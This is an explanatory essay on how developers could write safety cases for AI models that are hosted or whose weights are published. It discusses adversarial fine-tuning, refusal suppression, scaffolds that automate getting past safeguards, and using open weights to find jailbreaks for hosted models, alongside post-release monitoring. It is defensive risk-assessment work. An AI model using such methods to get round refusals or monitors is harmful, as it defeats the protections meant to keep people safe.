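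The baseline moved in this way during OpenAI's study. The researchers first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found to be a few points behind fine-tuned gpt-oss. Before they finished, other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, whose biology scores were close to those of fine-tuned gpt-oss. This lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, although the model itself was no safer.

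Wallace and colleagues accept the objection and recommend also considering absolute risk, so that a series of releases that each add a little risk doesn't push open models past a dangerous level. In the invented example, a fixed limit of 60 would stop the seventh release even though it was only 3 points above the sixth. The limit works only if someone sets it before the results come in, so METR's complaint about undisclosed thresholds applies here too. It also does little if other developers ignore it.

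A fixed limit needn't be permanent. Tse and colleagues argue that the acceptable level depends partly on how well society can withstand an attack. If software companies repair flaws faster, or suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders better, a model that was too dangerous to release in 2026 might be acceptable later. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) makes a similar argument for widening access in stages. But developers who want to release their models have an incentive to overestimate these defences, so raising the limit should depend on measured improvements.

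### Published tests and newer models

By late 2026, at least two companies, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, had published accounts of such tests. Thinking Machines Lab tested versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small with their refusals suppressed, and concluded that neither added material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. The company considered a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", so it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing capabilities easier to misuse.

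Outsiders can check less of this work than of OpenAI's. The model card for Inkling gives the conclusion about the altered versions but no dangerous-capability scores for them, and it doesn't state the imagined attacker's budget or skill. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which examined its dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

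Z.AI now co-sponsors a framework that calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. The framework describes a staged release of GLM-5.3 in which selected security partners examined the model first, other customers then got access through a service, and the weights were released last. Such early access can uncover problems while the developer can still act on them, but it doesn't by itself establish what the model could do after an attacker trained it further. Moonshot's hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro have the same limitation.

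Open-weight models have since become much more capable than gpt-oss. The scores below come from OpenAI's model card, the Inkling card and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

| Open-weight model | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Very hard expert questions, with tools (HLE) | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 80.9% | 19.0% | 62.4% |
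| Inkling-Small, July 2026 | 89.5% | 47.8% | 80.2% |
| Kimi K2.6, as tested by July 2026 | 91.1% | 54.0% | 80.2% |
| GLM-5.2, as tested by July 2026 | 89.5% | 54.7% | 80.0% |

The companies ran the tests somewhat differently. For example, OpenAI used a subset of the software tasks and let gpt-oss use tools on the science questions. But these differences probably don't explain the whole increase, particularly on the expert questions, where the newer scores are more than twice as high.

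The best open models have since caught up with leading hosted ones on some work. Amazon (2026) published test results on 1 December alongside its open-weight model Ergo. On DeepSWE, a software test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 per cent and Ergo 74.2 per cent, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 71 per cent. On scientific tasks carried out through a command line, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 35.7 per cent.

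These tests measure the general skills that gpt-oss lacked when it failed at cybersecurity, such as managing a long task and using tools properly, though none of them measures dangerous capability directly. Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance on the AI Security Institute's simulated networks also suggests that open models have advanced a long way in hacking since 2025, when gpt-oss couldn't complete any of OpenAI's five simulated attacks without help. The two sets of networks differed, so the results don't show how large the advance was.

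OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold therefore can't be carried over to the open models of late 2026. Even the finding that a new model adds little to existing open models means something different a year later. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to the open models of mid-2025, while Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling added little to the much more capable ones of mid-2026.

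## Writing a safety case that covers modified versions

To use a worst-case test as evidence in a safety case, a developer also needs a claim that the test could support and an argument connecting the two. The original claim about M is too narrow because it covers only M with filter F on the company's own website. The new claim has to cover every version of M that a given kind of actor could make or obtain with a given budget.

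### A claim about every version

Let $v_0$ be the version that the developer tested, $R(v_0)$ the yearly harm to expect from it, and $T$ the most harm the developer considers acceptable. The original claim is then $R(v_0) \le T$. The new claim is

$$\max_{v \,\in\, V(a,B,t)} R_a(v) \;\le\; T \qquad \text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } h.$$

- $v$ is a version, meaning a set of weights together with its scaffold and any safeguards around it.
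- $a$ is the kind of actor, such as a novice with no training in the dangerous subject.
- $B$ is the actor's budget of money, time and computing.
- $t$ is the time since release, and $h$ is the time of the next review, when the claim expires.
- $V(a,B,t)$ is the set of all versions that the actor could make or obtain by time $t$.
- $R_a(v)$ is the extra harm to expect each year if actors of this kind use version $v$, compared with what they would do without any AI model.
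- $\max$ picks out the most harmful version in the set.

The words "or obtain" matter because a novice can download a copy that an expert has altered. If the case covers several kinds of actor, the developer also has to add up the harm from all of them. Novices and criminal gangs might each cause slightly less harm than $T$ but together cause nearly twice as much as the developer considers acceptable.

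The claim is false if any version exceeds $T$, including one the developer never tested. So the developer needs reasons to think that the versions it didn't make are no worse than the ones it did, or worse by at most a stated amount. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

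The developer should choose $a$ and $B$ before running any tests. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan in advance. A developer that chose the attacker afterwards could pick one too weak to do much with the model.

The claim also has to be tied to a decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a published case arguing that Google DeepMind's models were incapable of scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own). The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. Offering M as a service for a year and publishing its weights are separate decisions, with different values of $h$ and different sets of versions.

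### The model cannot do the harm

An inability argument holds that a model couldn't cause the harm even if it had no safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until tests can settle them:

1. The main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this into conventional attacks and new kinds of attack.
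2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. One example is a person without technical expertise who finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest combinations, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.
3. The developer chooses tests that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag challenges. The model must not raise a non-expert's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up.
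4. The developer shows that the tests brought out the model's full ability. Against a sophisticated attacker, this means trying better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until more effort gains very little.

Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. Attackers may keep their best scaffolds secret, so the developer never learns how much they help. A state may also have better training data than the developer, such as a private collection of software flaws. Under the template, the developer addresses both problems by setting the danger threshold low enough that a somewhat better scaffold or dataset wouldn't make the model dangerous.

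Fine-tuning can also undermine the assumption about easy attacks. Someone could train a model so narrowly that it becomes good at one difficult technique while remaining poor at simpler ones. A developer that tested only the simpler techniques would miss the new ability.

The part of the argument about conventional attacks can work for both hosted and open-weight models, since it doesn't depend on safeguards. The part about new kinds of attack is harder to apply to open weights. Nobody can test in advance for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template has the developer watch for such attacks and take the model offline if necessary. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a version that gives the developer seven days to detect a new type of attack and withdraw the model. A developer can't withdraw weights it has published,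 and Goemans and colleagues accept that a safety case for an open-weight model may need more foresight.

### How much room to leave

An inability argument has to hold until the next review, so the developer needs a safety margin. Let $c$ be the best score that any tested version achieved on a set of dangerous tasks, $u$ an allowance for what testing missed, $g$ the expected gain per year from new scaffolds and training methods, and $\tau$ the score at which the model becomes too dangerous. The argument holds for $h$ years if

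$$c + u + gh < \tau.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best version of M scores 42 and the danger threshold is 70. A second team attacks M independently and gets 5 points more than the first, so the developer allows 8 points for what both teams may have missed. The developer also expects the score to rise by 12 points a year.

| | Hosted M, first year | Hosted M, second year | M with open weights from the start |
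|---|---|---|---|
| Best measured score | 42 | 55 | 42 |
| Allowance for what testing missed | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected gains until the next review | 12 | 12 | 12 a year, with no end |
| Total | 62 | 75 | Reaches 70 after 20 months |
| Below 70? | Yes | No | Only for the first 20 months |

In the first year, the hosted model has a margin of 8 points. By the review, better scaffolds have raised the measured score to 55, slightly more than the developer expected, so the argument no longer covers another full year. The developer can review M again within seven months, restrict access, or rely on a different argument.

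If the weights are public, the developer can review M as often as it likes but can't withdraw it. The period $h$ therefore has no end. The argument fails after

$$h^* = \frac{\tau - c - u}{g}$$

years, which is $20/12$ years, or 20 months, for M. Slower progress only delays the failure. With gains of 3 points a year, it would come after six years and eight months.

An inability argument can hold forever only if the gains eventually level off. Suppose they halve every year. If the first year's gain is 12 points, the total approaches 24, and M crosses the threshold, 20 points away, during the third year. With a first-year gain of 9 points, the total would stay below 18, so M would never reach the threshold. A developer would need strong evidence to assume that the gains will level off in time, since gains from scaffolds have been hard to predict even a year or two ahead.

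Tse and colleagues recommend a lower capability threshold for open-weight models, because more people can modify them and use them in more settings. If M were open-weight and its threshold were 55 instead of 70, the margin would run out after five months.

The formula adds the three amounts together, although a new scaffold might help a fine-tuned model much more than the original. It also assumes steady gains, when one new technique could add a year's worth at once. Published margins are often vague about such matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25 per cent for how it accounted for post-training enhancements. The framework referred to a "safety buffer" but didn't explain in enough detail which enhancements or forecasts it was based on. The review adds that the framework could include more detail on how the risks from enhancements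 differ between kinds of model, since users can often improve a reasoning model's results just by letting it compute for longer.

### Safeguards prevent the harm

By its second year, M may become capable enough to be dangerous, and the developer then has to argue that safeguards will prevent misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same sequence, with an inability case for a model that lacks dangerous capabilities and a case based on safeguards for one that has them.

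Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote such a case for a hosted assistant that would be dangerous if it answered every request. The case concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In their example, the developer pays a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long each success takes. The developer adds the time a real attacker would lose from each ban, instead of actually banning the red team's accounts.

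The developer then estimates the yearly damage. If novices make $n$ attempts a year and each success causes damage $D$, the expected damage is

$$L = nD\int_0^\infty p(s)\,f(s)\,ds,$$

where $s$ is the time spent on an attempt, $p(s)$ is the chance of success after that much time, and $f(s)$ describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Safeguards lower $p(s)$ because the attacker has to spend part of the time getting past them. The extra harm from the model is $L$ with the model available minus $L$ without it.

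Suppose novices attempt one kind of cyberattack ten times a year, each success causes $500 million of damage, and everyone gives up after 60 days. Getting past the safeguards takes 30 of those days, so an attacker gets only as far as they would in 30 days with an unguarded M. The developer accepts at most $100 million of extra damage a year. These numbers are also invented, and apply to M at a score of 75, which it might reach by the end of its second year.

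| | Chance of success per attempt | Expected damage a year | Extra damage from M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | $50 million | – |
| M with safeguards | 1.5% | $75 million | $25 million |
| M without safeguards | 4% | $200 million | $150 million |

A safety case may argue that a model is acceptable with its safeguards but not without them. This argument requires evidence that the red team is at least as skilled and well equipped as a novice attacker, that its requests resemble those an attacker would make, and that the safeguards it tested are no stronger than the ones in use. The developer also has to respond when somebody finds a way past the safeguards, and Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this. In a simulation with example numbers, risk crossed the acceptable level three months after the appearance of a method that defeated every safeguard, so a month was fast enough.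 They acknowledge that their approach doesn't suit attacks that need only a few requests or a few days.

The argument can fail if customers can fine-tune M but the red team couldn't. A customer might start with a model that refuses much less and spend less time on each harmful request, so the red team needs the same access to fine-tuning. The calculation also assumes that attackers make the same requests they would make to an unguarded model and gain little from making more of them each day. Scaffolds undermine both assumptions. Suppose a scaffold automates the search for ways past M's safeguards and cuts the time attackers lose from 30 days to five. If 55 days with an unguarded M give a 3.6 per cent chance of success, the extra damage rises to $130 million, even though nobody has changed M's weights.

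A developer that hosts its model can respond by improving the filters or closing accounts. The argument fails much sooner for open weights. Clymer and colleagues' case depends on the safeguards staying in place, which it expects partly because nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face show that this isn't true of open weights.

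Keeping dangerous material out of the training data can remain effective after a model is released, but it works by making the model less capable. It therefore belongs with the inability argument in a safety case, and the tests should include versions of the model retrained on the missing material.

### The release adds little to existing risk

Even if M could cause serious harm, publishing it might make little difference when similar models are already available. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. As summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the developer specifies the threat, estimates the risk and the strength of defences without open models, and presents evidence of what the release would add. It then considers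 how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states its assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models.

To account for modifications, the developer has to compare the worst version of the new model with the worst version of an existing one:

$$\Delta = \max_{v \in V_{\text{new}}} R_a(v) \;-\; \max_{v \in V_{\text{old}}} R_a(v).$$

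Suppose the most dangerous altered version of an existing open model would cause $120 million of extra damage a year, and an altered M would cause $150 million. Releasing M would then add $30 million a year. M as tested, with its safeguards, would cause only $25 million, so using that figure in the comparison would make M look safer than what people already have.

The difference can also change after release. Better scaffolds might raise the damage from the existing model to $130 million and the damage from M to $260 million. M's increase would be larger because it is better at planning long tasks. The release would then have added $130 million. If the damage from both models rose by the same amount, the difference would stay the same. A marginal-risk argument can therefore hold indefinitely for open weights, but the developer needs evidence about how much new methods would raise the damage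 from each model, not just the models' scores on the day of release.

The argument is easier to make for a hosted model, because few attackers would choose a monitored service if they could download an equally capable model and use it in private. But the argument may fail if the hosted model is much better than any open one, or if customers can fine-tune it for the harmful task.

The choice of baseline for measuring added risk can decide the result. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the baseline could be a world with or without current AI systems, and could include or exclude the developer's own earlier models. It warns against including models that competitors are expected to release, because each company could then justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless. It also recommends stating increases as absolute amounts instead of percentages, since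 a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

A baseline that rises with every release also lets small increases add up, which is why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open-weight release with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers also use inconsistent baselines. One remedy is to start from a world without language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk in that world from historical rates, past incidents and expert advice, then calculates what the models add. Against that baseline, an altered M adds $150 million and the existing model already added $120 million, both over the limit.

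### Society can absorb the harm

People can make misuse of M less damaging instead of making M itself less dangerous. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing what AI systems can do or how widely they have spread. It calls the capacity to adapt "resilience".

In the damage calculation, these measures lower either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage when it does. Suppose companies keep better backups and recover more quickly, so that a successful cyberattack costs $300 million instead of $500 million. An altered M would then cause about $90 million of extra damage a year, just under the $100 million limit. A scaffold that made attacks easier to launch could cancel this improvement. If it doubled attempts from 10 to 20 a year, the extra damage would be $210 million.

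The argument needs evidence that defences already work, not just plans to build them. For cyberattacks, this could include how quickly hospitals and power companies repair known flaws and recover from attacks. Averages can mislead, because attackers can look for the organisations with the weakest defences. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) recommends that anyone measuring resilience first define the outcome they care about, then identify the capacities that contribute to it. A country might cope well with cyberattacks but badly with an engineered disease, so a single national score would be little use in M's safety case.

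Resilience helps against both hosted and open-weight models, and it is one of the few protections that still work after someone has altered the weights. Open release may strengthen it, since defenders can run and adapt the model on their own computers. Tse and colleagues accept this benefit but say the net effect depends on whether defences improve faster than the models do and faster than attackers get hold of those models.

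The main difficulty is that the developer has very little control over resilience. It can give security teams early access to M, but it can't make a hospital replace its old computers. A safety case that relies on resilience therefore needs evidence from outside the company and must hold in every country that M can reach.

### One safety case for M, hosted and then open

Suppose the developer offers M as a hosted service for a year, renews the service for a second year and then considers publishing the weights. The safety case below covers cyberattacks attempted by novices with up to $30,000, and it uses the same invented numbers as before. The developer has estimated that a score of 70 corresponds to $100 million of extra damage a year, the most it considers acceptable.

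| Part of the case | Hosted M | M with open weights | Do the cases part here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Offer M for one year, then review | Publish the weights permanently | Yes |
| Actor | A novice with up to $30,000 | The same novice, who can also download copies altered by experts | Yes |
| Versions covered | M with customers' fine-tuning and scaffolds, behind the company's filters | Every version that anyone makes and shares, with or without filters | Yes |
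| Limit on extra damage | $100 million a year | $100 million a year | No |
| Inability, if released at the start | 62 points, below 70 until the review | Below 70 for 20 months | Yes |
| Inability, from the second year | Could reach 75 points, so the argument fails | Could reach 75 points, so the argument fails | No |
| Safeguards, from the second year | $25 million, so the argument holds while the company maintains them | $150 million once someone removes them, so the argument fails | Yes |
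| Marginal risk | Not needed | Adds $30 million to the $120 million from an existing open model | Yes |
| Resilience | Not needed | Needs damage per attack to fall from $500 million to below about $333 million | Yes |
| If the claim turns out to be false | Restrict or withdraw M | Warn people and help them defend themselves | Yes |

The company can justify the hosted service in the first year because M isn't capable enough, and in the second because its safeguards keep the extra damage within the limit. Those safeguards can't support an open release at the start of the second year. Whether the company can justify the release in some other way depends on what the limit covers. If it covers only what M adds to existing open models, $30 million is acceptable, but if it covers all the extra damage an altered M could do, $150 million is too much.

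The company should settle this question before it sees the numbers. It would be easy to choose the more convenient meaning afterwards.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to start with restricted access and release the weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm, once they are confident enough in how they are managing the risks. But M's year without serious incidents mostly shows that it was safe with its filters and account checks running, and an open release would remove both. The hosted period did provide useful evidence about scaffolds, which added 13 points in a year when the company had expected 12.

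Tse and colleagues would allow a full open release only if the risk from modified versions, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones, is broadly acceptable too. If it isn't, but other measures could make the risk tolerable, they suggest options such as access for vetted researchers or downloads for approved users. The company could share M with selected security teams this way and offer the general public only the hosted service. An approved user might still leak the weights, so the safety case would need evidence about how those users protect them.

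Publishing the weights would also weaken the case for the hosted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. Someone could look for ways past M's refusals on their own computer, where nobody would ban them, and then try the successful ones on the company's service. The estimate that safeguards delay an attacker by 30 days might no longer hold, and the company would have to run its red-team tests again.

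### Criticisms and replies

#### Confirmation bias

A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to conclude that it is safe. Barrett and colleagues warn that this can affect which evidence the company looks for and how it interprets what it finds. For instance, it might choose tests of dangerous capabilities that the model is likely to fail, which would make the model look safe. Testing modified versions involves even more such choices, because the company also decides how long to fine-tune the model, which scaffolds to build and when to stop.

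Barrett and colleagues respond by proposing that employees who didn't write the case look for flaws in it, followed by outside reviewers. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't inclined to assume the system was safe. For M, the reviewers should be able to make their own modified versions with the full budget of the imagined attacker. If they can only read the company's report, they may find mistakes in its reasoning but miss a scaffold that the company failed to build.

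#### Paper safety

Feakins and colleagues object that many AI safety cases begin too late. In established industries, engineers develop the case along with the system and use it to change the design. The researchers argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests. If a company writes the case after finishing its model, the case may become "paper safety", a document for approving a decision the company has already made.

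Their reply is to maintain the safety case from early design until the system is retired. The developer keeps a log of hazards, records what it did about each one, and names someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. Starting early is especially important for open weights because the most durable protection, filtering the training data, is possible only before training. The developer of M loses that option if it first considers altered versions when the model is finished. After an open release, the person responsible for the remaining risk can do very little to reduce it, and most of the people exposed to it never agreed to accept it.

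#### Weak quantification

The numbers in a safety case can look more certain than they are. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a cyber safety case, which had seven components that all had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in that part, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, because $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. With 90 per cent confidence in each, they would have been only about 48 per cent confident in that part. A full case has many more components, and several of them are predictions about what attackers will do.

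It isn't clear where such probabilities should come from. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to act as experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. On average, the copies gave a 62 per cent chance that limited knowledge of model enhancements would undermine the cyber template, and a 73 per cent chance that attackers having better data would. These figures are weak evidence, because the copies share the same training and blind spots and were judging a template whose designers expected others to reduce its problems. Still, they give developers a reason not to treat unseen modifications as a minor doubt.

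Goemans and colleagues stated their main claim in words because they thought a numerical limit would suggest more precision than current methods allow. Buhl and colleagues do include a numerical limit in their sample case, under which a yearly chance of one in 10 million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is unacceptable. No existing test of an AI model could measure a probability that small.

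Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally better than none, as long as people treat its results with caution. Numbers can show which assumptions matter most. M's inability argument holds for the first year if the gains are 50 per cent larger than expected (a total of 68 points), but not if they are twice as large (74 points). The company should therefore spend more effort on forecasting gains than on refining a measured score already well below the threshold. It can also choose cautious estimates, though Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

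Another reply is to support the same claim with separate arguments. If two arguments each have an 80 per cent chance of being sound and are fully independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 96 per cent. Arguments about modified models are rarely fully independent. M's inability and marginal-risk arguments both depend on the company's testers having come close to finding the most dangerous version, so a technique the testers missed could make both unsound.

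#### Unknown modifications

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases assume a system with clear boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing. An AI model's risks can change with fine-tuning, scaffolds and where people use it. Unlike an engineer listing the ways a valve might fail, the developer of M can't list all the tools that people will connect to it.

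Goemans and colleagues agree that nobody can be sure they have identified every relevant risk, and suggest this may be the central difficulty for AI safety cases. Monitoring after release only partly addresses this. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can't be confident of detecting a kind of attack it hasn't imagined, or estimate how much damage the attack might do before someone notices.

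A developer can list the kinds of change it considered, leave a margin for the rest and give its safety claim an expiry date. This may be enough for a hosted model, because the developer can update the case as the system changes, as Lee and colleagues recommend. An open-weight model stays in circulation after the claim expires, so the developer has to leave a large enough margin for changes it can't foresee, or show that people could cope with a model more dangerous than any version it managed to build.

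## Keeping the safety case valid after release

A margin and an expiry date protect M's safety case only against changes of roughly the size the company expected. If someone publishes a much better scaffold in month four, the claim could become false long before the review in month twelve.

### How an argument goes out of date

A new scaffold might let M complete attacks it used to fail at, which would undermine the inability argument. A tool that automates the search for ways past M's refusals would undermine the argument from safeguards. A cheaper fine-tuning method could let a novice with $30,000 do what used to take a professional team.

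The owner of a system may not be the one who changes it. Lee and colleagues point out that many businesses build on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. If the accountancy firm writes a safety case for its tax assistant and the provider then updates M, the firm's evidence is about a model it no longer uses.

Further training can greatly improve a model's hacking ability within months. The Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Z.AI's model card for GLM-5.3, both use the same base model, and every gain came from post-training. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. With a two-hour limit, GLM-5.2 solved 29 of the 869 hacking tasks in ExploitGym, and GLM-5.3 solved 105. With a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3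 solved 130 without any change to its weights.

A safety case for GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of 30 points on ExploitBench to cover two months of progress. Most attackers would have achieved a smaller gain by themselves, because few could have matched Z.AI's training. But even Z.AI was surprised by the gain. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, yet according to the model card, its hacking ability developed faster than expected.

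Comparisons with other models go out of date as well. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models hacked about as well as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A company whose safety case assumed open models would take eight months to catch up with M would now have to redo that part of the case.

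### Claims tied to measurements

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for noticing such changes as they happen, based on methods from the self-driving car industry. Lee and colleagues describe it as a semi-automated way to revise a safety case over time. Applied to M, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The company writes the case in a form that lets software track which claims depend on which others.
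2. It attaches a "safety performance indicator" to each important claim. This is a measurement that would reveal if the claim had stopped being true.
3. It sets a limit for each indicator in advance.
4. Software collects new measurements and compares them with the limits.
5. If a measurement crosses its limit, the software flags that claim and every claim that depends on it. People then decide whether to revise the case, change the system or withdraw it.

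The company might choose these indicators for hosted M. The limits are invented.

| Claim | Indicator | Review the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| M isn't capable enough to cause the harm | Best score by any tested version on the dangerous tasks | The score exceeds 50 at the start, or a limit that rises by one point a month |
| Safeguards cost a novice 30 days out of 60 | Days that the red team's attempts lose to refusals, filters and bans | The figure falls below 20 |
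| The company quickly repairs ways past the safeguards | Time from discovery to repair | Any repair takes more than a month |
| Customers' fine-tuning leaves refusals mostly intact | Share of tuned versions that fail a refusal test | More than 2 per cent fail |

The limit in the top row comes from M's safety margin, with the same threshold (70), allowance (8) and expected gains (12 a year) as before. With $r$ years left until the review, the best measured score $c$ has to satisfy

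$$c < 70 - 8 - 12r = 62 - 12r.$$

The limit is 50 at the start, when a full year of gains is still to come, and 62 on the day of the review.

### A new scaffold in the fourth month

Suppose M starts at 42, as before. Four months later, an outside programmer publishes a scaffold that makes a model check its own work and backtrack when it has made a mistake. The company had expected M to score about 46 by then, and the limit has risen to 54. M scores 57 with the new scaffold, so the software flags the inability claim.

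The claim isn't false yet. With the allowance of 8 points, the total is 65, and expected gains of one point a month would take it to 70 in five months. During the review, the company also tries the scaffold on a version of M that it has fine-tuned for the dangerous tasks. That version scores 60, so the total would reach 70 in only two months. Without the indicator, the company would have relied on a false claim from the sixth month until the review in the twelfth.

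The company also has to reconsider its forecast, because M gained at least 15 points in four months rather than the four points expected. If gains continued at even twice the expected rate, the two months would shrink to one. The company could use that time to limit long automated jobs to approved customers, or to bring forward the argument from safeguards it had planned for the second year.

If the company had published M's weights at the start, the same discovery would cut the time left from 16 months to two. The indicator would work just as well, but the company could not restrict the jobs or restore the safeguards.

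### Why this is hard in practice

Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for a cyber safety case. The demonstration shows that a developer could organise a case this way, but not that the method would catch a real problem in time.

Self-driving cars are easier to monitor. A car can record how often it brakes hard or comes too close to a cyclist, and its maker can check that record every day. M's provider can count refusals and blocked answers, but it can't observe how capable M would be in a scaffold it hasn't seen. Somebody has to find or build the scaffold and test M in it, so a good scaffold that an attacker keeps secret won't affect the indicator.

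Limits also create false alarms. If a company checks 20 independent indicators every month, and each has a 5 per cent chance of crossing its limit through random variation, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each month. Repeating a test that gives a surprising result before starting a full review would probably be better than loosening the limits, because with looser limits the company would notice real changes later.

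Software can detect when an indicator exceeds its limit, but it is much less likely to detect that the tests have stopped resembling real attacks. There is also no indicator for a kind of harm the company hasn't thought of. People therefore still have to reread the argument from time to time, even if every indicator is within its limit.

The company that sets the limits also loses money when it has to restrict M for crossing them. It could raise a limit shortly before M crosses it, or decide that the new scaffold doesn't count. Publishing the limits in advance, or giving them to an outside reviewer, would make either move harder to hide.

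Retesting everything after every small change would be too expensive. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, post-training methods, model design, tools or form of release. This works for changes the developer makes or knows about, and the developer could also use this list of changes to plan ahead.

### Approving changes in advance

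Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with software that its makers keep improving. Since a 2022 change in the law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again each time. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI software, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

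Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. The company's plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as the new version misses no more cases than the old one on a fixed set of test images. If the new version fails this test, the company keeps the old one. Retraining the software to diagnose a different disease would fall outside the plan and normally require a new application.

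M's developer could write a similar plan for changes that it controls:

- **Its own scaffold.** The company could add tools from an agreed list if M's score on dangerous tasks stayed below the current limit.
- **Its filters.** It could replace a filter with one that blocked at least as many harmful answers in the same tests.
- **Customers' fine-tuning.** It could allow small add-ons trained through its service if every finished version passed the refusal tests. Approving a type of data wouldn't be enough, since harmless data can weaken refusals unpredictably.

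The plan couldn't cover a kind of change the company hadn't foreseen, such as a customer connecting M to laboratory equipment. It would also be weak for agents that customers build on hosted M, because the company may see only the requests that reach its service. The company could set conditions for those customers and test likely scaffolds, but it couldn't approve each agent in advance unless it required customers to submit their agents.

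For open weights, the plan would cover only the company's own later releases. Someone who downloads M can alter it without permission and hasn't promised to follow the test protocol. The medical comparison is also limited because a manufacturer plans changes to make a device work better, while some people will change M to cause harm.

### What a developer can do after bad news

Suppose a researcher reports that M, in a new scaffold, can break into a common type of hospital computer. If the company hosts M, it can block the scaffold's pattern of requests, limit the number of attempts, suspend accounts or withdraw M that day. Customers may lose a service they depend on, and an attacker keeps whatever M has already produced, but the company can stop further use of its copy.

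After publishing the weights, the company can release a safer version of M, but Tse and colleagues note that such updates work only if the people running the model choose to adopt them. A hospital would probably want the safer version, but an attacker would keep the old one, and so might a business that had spent months building on it.

The company can still ask websites to remove copies, warn the makers of the hospital software and help them repair the flaw. These measures depend on other people, so they take longer and may reach only some of those at risk. Continuing to test M after an open release is therefore still useful, because earlier warning gives hospitals more time to prepare.

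### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can release a model to more people in stages, looking for problems while it can still act on them. It might start with its own staff, then add vetted outside partners, then customers of a hosted service, and publish the weights last. If partners discover something dangerous, the developer can delay or cancel the next stage.

Each stage provides evidence only about what its participants tried. To learn how dangerous M becomes after someone fine-tunes it for attacks, the developer has to let some partners alter the model and give them enough time and computing power to do it properly.

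A fixed timetable weakens the process because the next stage begins on a set date regardless of what the partners have found. The developer could instead publish the weights only after independent testers with full access have failed to produce a version that exceeds an agreed limit.

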